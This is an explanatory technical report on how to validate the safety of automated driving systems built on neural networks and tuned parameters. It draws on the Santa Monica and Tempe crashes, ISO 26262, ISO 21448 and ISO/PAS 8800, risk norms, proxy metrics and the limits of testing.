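# Validating the safety of automated driving systems that depend on machine learning and large tuned parameter sets

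## How a learned driving system works and what its validation must show

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it to handle. Driverless robotaxis use such systems. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, according to the title of its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

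Validation means checking that an automated driving system (ADS) is acceptably safe for its intended use. An engineer validating a brake calliper can start from the drawings, because a person chose each dimension and can explain why. Much of an ADS has no equivalent design record. Engineers choose the general structure of a neural network, and a training procedure then sets the numbers inside it from recorded or simulated driving. Those numbers determine when the car brakes, but nobody can explain why any one of them has its particular value.

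### One pedestrian, four stages

On 23 January 2026, near a school in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old got out of a queued car and quickly crossed the road between that car and a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. An empty Waymo car was approaching in the other lane at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary notice from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport crashes. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her.

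The traditional way to build software for such a moment is a chain of four stages.

Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian". A child behind an SUV first appears as a fragment, perhaps a shoe beyond the bumper. A network gives the fragment a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold determines whether that score counts as a detection. A tracker then links detections from one sensor frame to the next. It usually reports an object only after several detections in a row, because single-frame detections are often false.

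Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. For the child, it might assign separate probabilities to her continuing to run, stopping or turning back.

Planning generates many candidate trajectories (a trajectory is a path with a speed at every point) and picks the one with the lowest cost. In a simple planner the cost is a weighted sum:

cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × harsh braking + w₃ × delay + …

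The weights w₁, w₂, w₃ specify how much braking discomfort is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. They also affect the car's behavior before the child appears, since the weight on delay helps determine how fast the car passes a row of stopped vehicles.

Control converts the chosen trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle. It has its own adjustable numbers, such as one that sets how strongly it corrects an error in speed.

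The following calculation uses invented figures to show how these numbers interact. It does not reconstruct the Santa Monica crash. Suppose the child steps into the car's path 5 metres ahead, the sensors deliver ten frames a second, and the car brakes at a constant 7 m/s² from the moment the tracker reports her. If the tracker takes n frames to report her, the car travels for n/10 seconds before it brakes. At initial speed v, the speed at impact is the square root of v² − 2 × 7 × (5 − v × n/10). If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

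| Frames required (invented) | Approach at 17 mph | Approach at 15 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stops 11 cm short | stops 1.1 m short |
| 2 | hits at 6.7 mph | stops 45 cm short |
| 3 | hits at 9.9 mph | hits at 4.0 mph |

Waiting for one frame gives the best result in the table, but the table doesn't include the times a car braked hard for a plastic bag. A developer can also avoid the collision by leaving the tracker at two frames and raising the planner's weight on risk near parked cars, so that the car arrives at 15 mph.

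Several stages of a driving system failed together in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the NTSB, a test car run by Uber detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before it struck her. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software treated her as a new object each time her class changed, so the prediction stage lost her earlier movement. The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Smart Cities Dive describes a hand-chosen one-second delay that then held back emergency braking. Uber's engineers had wanted to avoid needless violent manoeuvres, and their design ruled out emergency braking that could soften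 a crash but not prevent it. The design relied on the human operator, who was looking down at her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, a speed at which a car travels about 17 metres in one second.

### Kinds of parameter, and how many

A parameter is any number that developers adjust during development to set the system's behaviour. The description so far includes or implies four kinds.

| Kind | What it does in the pedestrian scene | Usual way of setting it | Rough number |
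|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights | Turn pixels and laser returns into a score for "pedestrian" | Training | Thousands in 1989; up to billions in large models now |
| Planner cost weights | Trade collision risk against discomfort and delay | By hand, or fitted to human driving | Tens |
| Decision thresholds and delays | Fix when a score counts as a detection, or how long to wait before braking | By hand, after tests | Dozens to hundreds |
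| Calibration values | Tell the software where each sensor sits and points | Measurement, repeated during the car's life | Six per sensor for position and angle, plus several per camera lens |

The last column gives orders of magnitude, and products differ widely. The history of network weights is easier to document. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes ALVINN, a 1989 steering network with 960 inputs, four hidden neurons and 30 outputs, or about 4,000 weights if every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. A steering network that the chip maker NVIDIA built in the 2010s had 250,000 weights. It drove ten highway miles without intervention, although the test assessed only lane keeping. Some makers now use vision-language models in their cars, which process images and text together and commonly have billions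 of weights.

The hand-set parameters are far fewer, and each has a name and a value that someone chose, but they are still hard to oversee. *ROCAS* is a tool for finding which settings caused a crash in Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. *ROCAS* (2024) reports configurable parameters in all four of Apollo's main modules. There are so many that the tool first cuts the list of possible causes, by 85.8% on average, before it searches for the settings responsible.

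Training sets the network weights. In supervised learning, developers collect examples that pair an observation with the correct output, such as a camera frame with a box drawn round a child, or a traffic scene with the path an expert driver took. The weights start at random values. The network produces outputs for a batch of examples, and a loss function measures their error. The training procedure uses calculus to find how to change each weight to reduce that error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats, often millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the network isn't given correct outputs. It drives in a simulator, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both methods optimise a stand-in for safe driving. Kuutti and colleagues note that when a network learns from recorded experts, its mistakes never affect its later inputs during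 training, whereas on the road a small steering error can lead to situations that the expert never entered.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

The four-stage chain is a modular design. If the car brakes late, an engineer can check the object list to see whether perception or planning caused the delay. The weakness is in the connections between modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a perception module may raise its detection score in ways that hardly help planning, and that the planner works from a summary that has discarded part of what the sensors recorded. For example, a human driver might slow down for an open car door outside a school, but a list of boxes with speeds may have no way to represent the door.

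In an end-to-end system, one network maps sensor data to a planned path, and training adjusts the whole network to improve that path. The NVIDIA network was an extreme case that mapped pixels directly to a steering command. Most recent designs instead output a trajectory, which other software can check for collisions or for leaving the road before an ordinary controller follows it. Many also keep inner representations that an engineer can inspect, such as a map of occupied space. Guan and colleagues still count such systems as end-to-end because the final driving objective shapes these representations during training. They also point out that when a jointly trained network fails, it can be hard to tell which part was responsible. The network may also have learned a shortcut, such as relying on the car's own current motion, which is a good guide to the next second of driving unless something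 changes suddenly, as when a child steps into the road.

Some cars on the road in 2026 combine the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single large model in which a fast encoder merges camera, lidar and radar data and a slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. The model is end-to-end in that error signals pass through all of it during training, but it also outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate layer on the car checks each trajectory before the car follows it. The full model is too large to run in a vehicle, so Waymo installs a smaller one trained to imitate it.

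Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* concludes from this description that Waymo's fleet runs a model trained end to end, as Tesla's does. Waymo distinguishes the systems on other grounds. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky because even the best models hallucinate and a moving car cannot discard a bad output and try again. Both accounts can be right, because the first concerns how the model is trained and the second concerns what surrounds it when it drives. But Waymo is describing its own product and criticising its rivals', so its account is not independent evidence that the checking layer works. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too, so it probably has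 tuned parameters of its own. For someone validating a system, the label matters less than which intermediate results an outsider can still read and test while the car is driving.

### Two kinds of checking, two kinds of hazard

Verification is checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation also covers the case where the requirements are incomplete. The Tempe crash shows why engineers need both. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software did not classify the woman as a pedestrian, or predict that she would cross, because she was outside a crosswalk. A test team could have verified that the software handled pedestrians at crosswalks perfectly and still released a car with the same flaw. People cross between junctions on any city street, so a city ODD includes them whether or not a requirement mentions them. A narrower ODD, such as a motorway in dry weather, leaves less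 to validate, provided the car can detect when it is about to leave that ODD.

Two international standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers harm caused by a malfunction in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, whether from a broken wire, a failing memory chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with harm that occurs without a malfunction, either because the design is not good enough for the situation or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. Most of the difficulty with learned components falls under ISO 21448. For example, if a car misses a pedestrian because a memory error changed a network weight, the hazard falls under ISO 26262, but if the car misses her when every weight has exactly the value that training gave it, no part has failed and the hazard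 falls under ISO 21448.

The open question about the Santa Monica collision is whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into this five days after the collision. NHTSA's opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), alleges no defective part. The limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, and a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, according to the NTSB. A car doing 17 mph there was therefore legal. Waymo's defence is a calculation that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even if the calculation is sound, it takes the car's situation as the starting point, and a careful human might have been going slower to begin with.

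"Appropriate caution" is close to how a safety goal is first worded. A safety goal is a top-level safety requirement for the vehicle, which engineers derive from a hazard analysis before they build the system. One might be "the car shall not collide with a pedestrian whom it could have avoided". The behaviour that must satisfy the goal comes later, from tuning, which is the repeated adjustment of parameters, by training or by hand, until measured behaviour improves. No single parameter corresponds to the goal. In the invented example above, a tracker setting and a planner weight could each prevent the same collision, and in a trained network the influence on that outcome may be spread over millions of weights, all of which also affect other situations. An engineer therefore cannot point to the part of the system that meets the goal, as one could with a brake calliper. The evidence has to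 come from the behaviour of the whole system, across an ODD too varied to test exhaustively, and the next round of tuning may change that behaviour.

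## Turning a safety goal into a measurable requirement

Carmakers were deriving safety goals long before they put neural networks in cars. They use a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which ISO 26262 places near the start of development. For each hazard, HARA produces a goal in words and a grade that determines how rigorous the later work has to be. It doesn't produce a number that can be measured on the road, which a learned driving system eventually requires.

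### From hazard to integrity level

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) divides HARA into three steps. In the first, engineers list malfunctions that could lead to a hazard by brainstorming, working through the design to ask how each part could fail, or searching records of past failures. For a city robotaxi, the list would include "does not brake for something in its path" and "brakes hard for nothing".

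Engineers then consider each malfunction in the situations where the car might be driving. Failing to brake may kill someone outside a school but does no harm in an empty car park. A malfunction combined with a situation where it can cause harm is called a hazardous event. Engineers rate how often the car is in that situation, known as exposure, from E0 ("almost never") to E4 ("very frequently"). For many situations, they can take the rating from standard tables, such as those of the German car industry's association.

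The last step adds two more ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether an average driver in a fit state could still avoid the harm. C3 is for events that such a driver would often fail to control. If no rating is zero, engineers add all the ratings together. A sum of 7 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10 gives D, the strictest. Below 7, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

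| Hazardous event (all ratings invented) | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a crossing pedestrian; city street, no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| No braking for a crossing pedestrian; city street, attentive driver | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| No braking for a crossing pedestrian; motorway, no driver | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | ASIL A |
| Hard braking for nothing; city street, car close behind | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |

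Each event with an ASIL gets a safety goal with the same level. For the driverless car in the city, the goal might be "the car shall not hit a crossing pedestrian whom it could have avoided", at ASIL D. The requirements that engineers derive from the goal also inherit its level, and ISO 26262 prescribes development and test methods to match. For software, the standard regulates how carefully people write and check the code rather than setting a failure rate, because a conventional program either contains a given bug or doesn't.

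ISO 21448 applies when a network misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning. It derives goals from hazards in a similar way, but requires an acceptance criterion instead of an ASIL. This criterion is the measurable threshold for meeting the goal, and the developer has to choose its value.

HARA also fits driverless cars badly for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Its controllability rating assumes a driver, and without one nearly every serious event gets a C3 unless other road users can get out of the way. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, 2020) adds two objections. The number of relevant situations may be vast, and an ADS's decisions change its own exposure. A car that slows beside parked vehicles will meet fewer emergencies than one that doesn't, so the E rating depends partly on planner weights that developers have yet to tune. *On Quantification for SOTIF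 Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticizes earlier work on quantifying risk on the same grounds, since exposure to a class of scenarios can't be independent of the system that drives through them.

A complete HARA for a driverless vehicle is possible if the vehicle's job is small enough. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) presents one for an unsupervised vehicle that protects roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder. This ODD is about as narrow as a public road offers, and a HARA for city driving would have to list far more kinds of situation.

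### Where decomposition stops

Suppose the HARA is done and engineers start breaking the pedestrian goal down. The figures here are invented. The car drives at up to 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, and brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs 8.9 metres to stop once the brakes are working fully. The engineers allow perception 0.2 seconds to report a pedestrian, planning 0.1 seconds to react and the brakes 0.2 seconds to build up pressure. During that half-second the car travels another 5.6 metres. The total is 14.5 metres, which they round up to 15. The goal has become three requirements:

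- Perception shall report a pedestrian in the car's path within 0.2 seconds, from at least 15 metres away.
- Planning shall command full braking within 0.1 seconds of that report.
- Control shall reach 7 m/s² within 0.2 seconds of the command.

A test engineer can check the planning and control requirements with instruments on a track, but the perception requirement contains the word "pedestrian", which nobody can define completely. The word covers a person on crutches, a child in a cardboard robot costume, a worker climbing out of a manhole, and the woman in the Tempe crash, who was pushing a bicycle, but not a life-size figure in a bus advertisement. Engineers can add a clause for each of these cases, but each clause would also have to specify how such a person appears to a camera at dusk, in rain, or with only a shoe showing past a bumper. If anyone could write a complete specification,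 a programmer could implement it in ordinary code, and the car wouldn't need a neural network to recognize pedestrians.

Developers therefore use examples in place of the requirement that nobody could write. They collect images, have people draw boxes around the pedestrians, and train the network to reproduce the boxes.

The instructions given to the people who draw bounding boxes partly define "pedestrian" in practice. They determine, for example, whether to mark someone who is four-fifths hidden and how to label a cyclist who has got off to walk. These are safety decisions, but they don't appear in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA).

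Omissions are also harder to find in a collection of images than in a written description. A reviewer may notice that the phrase "adults and children on foot" leaves out people in wheelchairs, but to find the same omission in two million images, the reviewer has to think of wheelchairs first and then search for them. A good test score won't reveal the omission either, because developers usually take the test images from the same collection as the training images. A network can therefore score 99% even if the collection contains no wheelchairs.

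### Three ways to set a number

A safety requirement can specify how often the car may fail to report a pedestrian. The car would certainly violate a requirement to report every pedestrian, because no detector finds them all.

The most direct method is to set an acceptable crash rate for the whole vehicle, such as one fatal crash per a given number of miles. Other industries already use numerical targets. Aviation, for example, sets them for failure conditions it classes as "major" or worse. A rate is easy to state, but someone still has to justify the value.

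One justification is comparison with human drivers. Engineers use "positive risk balance" to mean that an ADS must be safer than an average human driver. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so an ADS could meet this requirement and still hit pedestrians whom a careful driver would have avoided. Waymo's calculation for the Santa Monica collision used a fully attentive human instead, which is a harder standard to beat. Records of human driving also may not represent the situations an automated vehicle gets into, because it may drive differently, as *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns.

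Warg and colleagues propose a quantitative risk norm to replace the usual hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). They first define classes of harm and set a limit on how often each may occur. They then define types of incident, assign them to the classes, and use the resulting frequency limits as the safety goals.

*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies the idea to pedestrians. It sorts collisions by impact speed, which correlates strongly with injury, and gives each band a minimum average time between accidents. Dividing the average time between pedestrian encounters by that minimum gives the allowed probability of an impact per encounter:

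allowed impact probability = time between encounters ÷ minimum time between accidents

As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 100 hours. If the norm allows one impact above 25 mph in 10 million hours, the car may have such an impact in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters. If it allows one impact below 10 mph in 100,000 hours, the limit for those impacts is 1 in 1,000 encounters.

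Speed bands cover collisions more completely than a list of situations does. Every collision with a pedestrian happens at some speed, so bands that cover all speeds include every collision, even one in a situation that no analyst imagined. A norm also gives a sensible way to count a case like Santa Monica, because an impact at under 6 mph uses up part of the allowance for slow impacts, whoever was to blame. If the goal were instead never to hit a pedestrian when the collision is avoidable, investigators would have to settle whether that collision was avoidable.

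One weakness of the norm is that someone must decide how many struck pedestrians are tolerable. Engineers have no special authority to make that decision, and better engineering can't remove the need for it. An average over all driving can also hide a concentration of risk. For example, a car could meet its yearly limit even if most of its collisions happened near schools.

Once the limits exist, developers can meet them by improving the car or by making it drive more cautiously. *A Formal-Methods Approach* describes repeated rounds of improvement, simulation and testing until the car is safe enough to drive at 70 km/h. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* covers more cautious driving, deriving constraints on the car's decisions from its capabilities, the conditions outside and relevant statistics. A car with a weaker detector might meet the same limit by passing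 parked vehicles more slowly.

### From fatal crashes to missed detections

A perception team can't do much with a crash rate until someone converts it into a requirement on the detector. The table shows this conversion in stages. All its assumptions are invented, including the starting target of 1 fatal crash per 100 million miles.

| Stage | Invented assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miles to hours | The car averages 30 mph | 3 fatal crashes per 10 million hours |
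| Share for crossing pedestrians | One third of the total | 1 per 10 million hours |
| Fatal crashes to all collisions | One struck pedestrian in ten dies | 1 collision per million hours |
| Collisions to missed detections | The car must react to a crossing pedestrian once per 100 hours, and hits anyone it misses | 1 miss per 10,000 encounters |

The first conversion is 30 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0000003, or 3 in 10 million per hour. The last is the ratio from the risk norm, 100 hours divided by a million. Unlike this budget, a real one would have to allow for collisions in which the car detects a pedestrian but hits them anyway because of a planning or braking error.

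*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also lets engineers derive the figure by assuming that the hazardous behaviour happens every time the situation occurs, then calculating the risk. On the table's assumptions, a car that never braked for pedestrians would kill one every 1,000 hours. The budget allows one death every 10 million hours, so braking has to cut the risk by a factor of 10,000. The framework then passes such quantitative requirements down through the design. It cites IEC 61508, the general safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, as an example of assigning higher integrity levels to lower accepted failure rates. For a function that acts on demand, 1 failure in 10,000 demands is the boundary between IEC 61508's third level and its fourth, the strictest.

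The arithmetic so far is sound, given the assumptions, but detectors work on frames, so the perception team will want to know how many frames the detector may miss. Suppose the car processes ten frames a second and has one second in which a detection would still help. If each frame is an independent chance to see the pedestrian, the car misses her only when all ten frames fail. The highest allowable frame-level miss rate m then satisfies m¹⁰ = 1/10,000, which gives m ≈ 0.4, so the detector could miss 40% of frames and still meet the requirement. Even with a tracker that waits for three detections among the ten frames, it could miss about a fifth of them.

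Frames a tenth of a second apart are far from independent. They show the same person in the same coat against the same background, so a network that misses her in one frame is likely to miss her in the next. In the extreme case, where the network sees a person in either all ten frames or none, the allowed frame-level miss rate is 1 in 10,000. For the same safety goal and crash budget, this requirement on the detector is about 4,000 times stricter than if the frames were independent.

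An average miss rate does not distinguish random misses from persistent ones. Suppose a detector misses 5% of frames at random for most people, but misses every frame for 1 person in 1,000, perhaps because the training data included nobody in a wheelchair. The persistent misses raise the overall miss rate only from 5.0% to 5.1%, but they make the car fail in at least 1 encounter in 1,000, which is ten times the budget. The Tempe crash showed that a perception problem can last several seconds on a real road.

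Adding a second sensor brings in the same assumption of independence. If camera and lidar each miss 1 encounter in 100, independently, both miss in 1 in 10,000, which exactly meets the target. But suppose that in 1 encounter in 1,000 something makes both miss, such as a parked SUV that blocks both light and laser pulses. The car then misses at least 1 encounter in 1,000, however good each sensor is the rest of the time. The two sensors' networks can also share a weakness if they were trained on bounding boxes drawn by the same people under the same instructions.

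Engineers would have to measure how often errors persist or coincide to correct the calculation, and such errors are rare. Under the table's assumptions, a car would have to drive for a million hours, or 30 million miles, to encounter 10,000 crossing pedestrians, and a car that exactly met the target would miss one of them.

A limit on misses isn't enough by itself either, because a team can always reduce misses by lowering the detection threshold, which causes more false alarms. The detector also needs a limit on false alarms. At ten frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour, so if one false detection were enough to trigger the brakes, a false-alarm rate of one per million frames would make the car brake unnecessarily about every 28 hours.

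### The Swedish workshops

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when automotive engineers tried to fit deep neural networks into ISO 26262. The project brought together the Swedish institute RISE, the truck maker Volvo AB, Volvo Cars and two engineering firms. The researchers held six workshops with industry, reviewed 64 papers and surveyed 49 practitioners.

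To give participants a shared example, the organisers used a camera-based detector whose only task was to spot animals. The participants wanted it to be robust. It should neither miss an animal nor trigger emergency braking that could cause a rear-end crash, even at dusk, in rain or in sun glare. When they discussed what "robust" meant, they typically answered "something you can trust". Borg and colleagues concluded that research still had to establish how to specify and verify an acceptable level of robustness.

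Training data raised a similar difficulty. The participants agreed that the data had to match how the car would be used, including the camera's position and the country and city. They included both car and truck makers, and they asked how far images taken from a car's height could be used for a truck. When examples stand in for a requirement, this is the same as asking whether a requirement written for one vehicle is valid for another.

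The workshops also produced a list of questions that ISO 26262 left open. Participants couldn't tell whether a network should count as a software unit or as a larger component, and they asked what the required test coverage could mean. For ordinary code, engineers check that their tests have run every branch. A typical image network performs much the same multiplications on every picture, so a test on one picture can run almost all of its code but provide very little evidence about its safety. Code inspection doesn't help much either, because a reviewer may have to read hundreds of millions of weights.

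The participants also asked whether to treat a misclassification as a hardware failure, since ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware failures. But those targets are for parts that fail at random, and a network's mistakes tend to recur whenever similar conditions do (the error-persistence problem). Another question was which accuracy measures belonged in a requirement.

Borg and colleagues concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and they expected the industry to need new standards rather than amendments to the old one. Their literature review supports the concern about specification, since none of the solutions proposed in the papers addressed the problem of specifying requirements.

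The survey is weaker evidence. Of the 49 respondents, 29 agreed that their organisations found verification and validation of machine-learning features particularly challenging, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. But the researchers recruited respondents through the project's own network and LinkedIn groups. Only 20 worked mainly in the automotive industry, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The survey shows what some safety practitioners thought in the summer of 2017. The argument that the standard and the technology conflict rests on the standard's individual requirements, such as inspection and coverage, which anyone can check against how a neural network works.

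### ISO/PAS 8800 and its successors

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, to address this gap. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO uses when industry needs guidance before a full International Standard is ready. It adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to cover AI components.

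Several parts correspond closely to the workshop questions. One annex analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, which suggests that the committee took the conflict seriously. Others cover the usual performance metrics and how to identify software units within a neural network. The main text has a chapter on deriving safety requirements for AI systems, including how to define the range of inputs and how to design metrics and thresholds. The chapter on data gives a dataset its own requirements, design, safety analysis, verification, validation and maintenance, much as older standards do for a component. If examples have to stand in for a specification, engineers can at least check them as they would a specification.

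The ISO document doesn't supply the missing number because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for it to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument for their own project, a reasoned case that the AI components are safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The older standards still cover hazard analysis. A perception team can use the document to refine and defend a figure such as "1 miss in 10,000 encounters", but has to get the initial figure elsewhere. ISO also notes that the document deals mainly with machine learning in general and doesn't go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, the technology that troubled the Swedish engineers.

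ISO already lists the specification as due for revision, and its replacement is at an early stage. On 3 March 2026, ISO received proposals for two parts of a full International Standard: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Two weeks later, ISO dropped an older proposal, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have produced another Publicly Available Specification. ISO registered both new parts as projects on 7 October 2026.

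The requirements in Part 2 are to apply to any AI technology and any use, and later parts are to add more detailed requirements for machine learning. Work on two companion reports began in June 2026. One is *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, and in the other ISO plans to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. Until the new standard is published, a developer who needs a maximum miss rate for pedestrians has to choose one and justify it.

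## What tuning a large parameter set does to verification

Suppose a developer has set, and can justify, a limit of 1 missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. With ordinary software, engineers would trace this requirement to the code that implements it, review and test that code, and assume that whatever they haven't changed still works. Tuning weakens each of these steps. The effect is clearest in networks with millions of weights, but tuning a few dozen parameters by hand can produce most of it.

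### Training on a stand-in for the goal

Training needs a quantity that can be computed for every example. "Does not hit pedestrians" isn't such a quantity, so developers use an average error instead. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, ignores how dangerous a mistake is. Classifying a person as road is far worse than classifying a bus as a truck, but the loss doesn't distinguish them. Safety engineers usually calculate risk as frequency times severity. An average over recorded driving reflects frequency, but it reflects severity only if developers add it, for instance by giving some errors more weight.

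Common test metrics have the same gap. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car doing 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The usual metrics count that miss the same as missing someone directly in front of the car, which makes the detector look worse than it is. They can also overstate a detector's performance, because a test set full of large, unobstructed objects hides poor results on the hard ones.

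An invented example shows how far tuning for the average can move a single threshold from the goal. Suppose the detector gives each object a raw score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for harmless objects such as plastic bags and 5 for pedestrians. The car meets ten harmless objects an hour and has to react to one pedestrian every 100 hours. It brakes for anything that scores above the threshold.

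| Threshold (invented) | Pedestrians missed | Braking for nothing | Errors of both kinds in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 1 in 10,000 | Once an hour | About 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 740 | Every 4 hours | About 2,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 44 | Every 74 hours | 137 |
| 4 | 1 in 6 | Every 3,200 hours | 19 |

Only the first row meets the developer's limit, but at that setting the car would brake for harmless objects too often for anyone to ride in it. A tuning program that minimised the total number of errors would settle at about 3.9, where the detector misses roughly one pedestrian in eight, because harmless objects outnumber pedestrians by 1,000 to 1 and every error counts the same. For 1.28 to be the best threshold, the program would have to weight one missed pedestrian more heavily than 400,000 false brakings. Any choice of threshold implies such a weighting, whether or not anyone has written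 it down. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the team needs a detector that separates pedestrians from bags more clearly.

*Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023) plots the same trade-off for a real system that detects lane changes on motorways. Choosing the threshold means balancing early, reliable detection against the F1 score, a standard measure that combines misses and false alarms.

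Scores for a whole drive are proxies too. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tests driving agents in the CARLA simulator on families of similar scenes, such as a gap between obstacles that varies in width, where the agent can get through in some variants and should stop in others. An agent that gets through every passable gap and never stops receives a decision accuracy of 0.50. On the conventional driving score, BridgeDrive came fourth with 71.8, yet its decision accuracy of 0.26 was worse than every other agent's. TF++ came last on the driving score, with 59.5, but in one such test it stopped at every gap that was too narrow. A team that tuned for the driving score would have picked BridgeDrive over TF++, despite its lower decision accuracy.

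Developers sometimes choose a less direct proxy for safety because the more direct one is too noisy. *PRISM* (2026) found that an end-to-end driving model's collision rates varied widely between training runs, and so relied mainly on L2 error, the distance between the planned path and the path a human drove. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared planners' L2 error with how well they drove in simulation. The planner with the largest L2 error also drove worst, but the two measures didn't rank the better planners, UniAD and VAD, consistently. L2 error can therefore help identify a very bad planner, but it can't establish which of two good ones is safer.

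### Weights without requirements

Traceability means linking each requirement to the part of the design that implements it and to the tests that check it. It can work well for a hand-set parameter. For example, if the tracker waits for two frames at ten frames a second, a reviewer can calculate a delay of 0.2 seconds and compare it with the 0.2 seconds that the perception requirement allows.

A network weight has no such link. Abrecht and colleagues observe that training, not the designers, mostly determines which features a network extracts from an image, and that people can't interpret most of those features. A full printout of the weights wouldn't help much. ALVINN, the 1989 steering network, had four hidden neurons with 990 connections each. If an engineer swaps two of those neurons and their connections, about half the numbers in the printout change, but the car steers exactly as before.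 The four neurons have 24 possible orders, so at least 24 different printouts produce the same steering. Yet a large enough change to just the four weights that feed one output could make the car favour a single steering angle whatever the camera shows. How much the weights change is therefore a poor guide to how much the behaviour changes. A checksum can confirm that a car is running the approved weights, but it can't show what they do.

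This also makes the usual tools for analysing failures less effective. In a fault tree, engineers start from a hazard and work back through the combinations of faults that could cause it. For a late brake application, one branch might end at a worn valve and another at a wrong delay setting. A branch that reaches "the network missed the pedestrian" stops there, because nobody can name the causes of the miss. Willers and colleagues list fault trees among the methods that are harder to apply when a network is incomprehensible, along with common-cause analysis, which looks for single faults that defeat several safeguards.

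Engineers can still trace a requirement to decisions made before training. A requirement about wheelchair users can lead to a batch of images, labeling instructions, and a separate test set. Abrecht and colleagues want developers to justify such choices, including the loss function and the network's structure, with evidence about possible side effects. These choices control the network's behavior less directly than a delay setting controls a delay. Adding wheelchair images can alter every weight in the network, so improving the results for one group may affect the results for another.

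### Changing anything changes everything

Twenty settings with five possible values each give 5²⁰ combinations, or about 9.5 × 10¹³. Testing each combination once in a single traffic scene would take about 3,000 years at a thousand simulated tests a second.

Testers of ordinary software often cover every pair of values rather than every full combination. Twenty settings with five values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 in all. One test covers 190 of them, so 25 tests is the theoretical minimum, and a practical plan needs somewhat more. This works well if faults come from one or two settings at a time, but it isn't guaranteed to find a fault that needs three. It also doesn't carry over to network weights, which number in the millions and can take a vast range of values.

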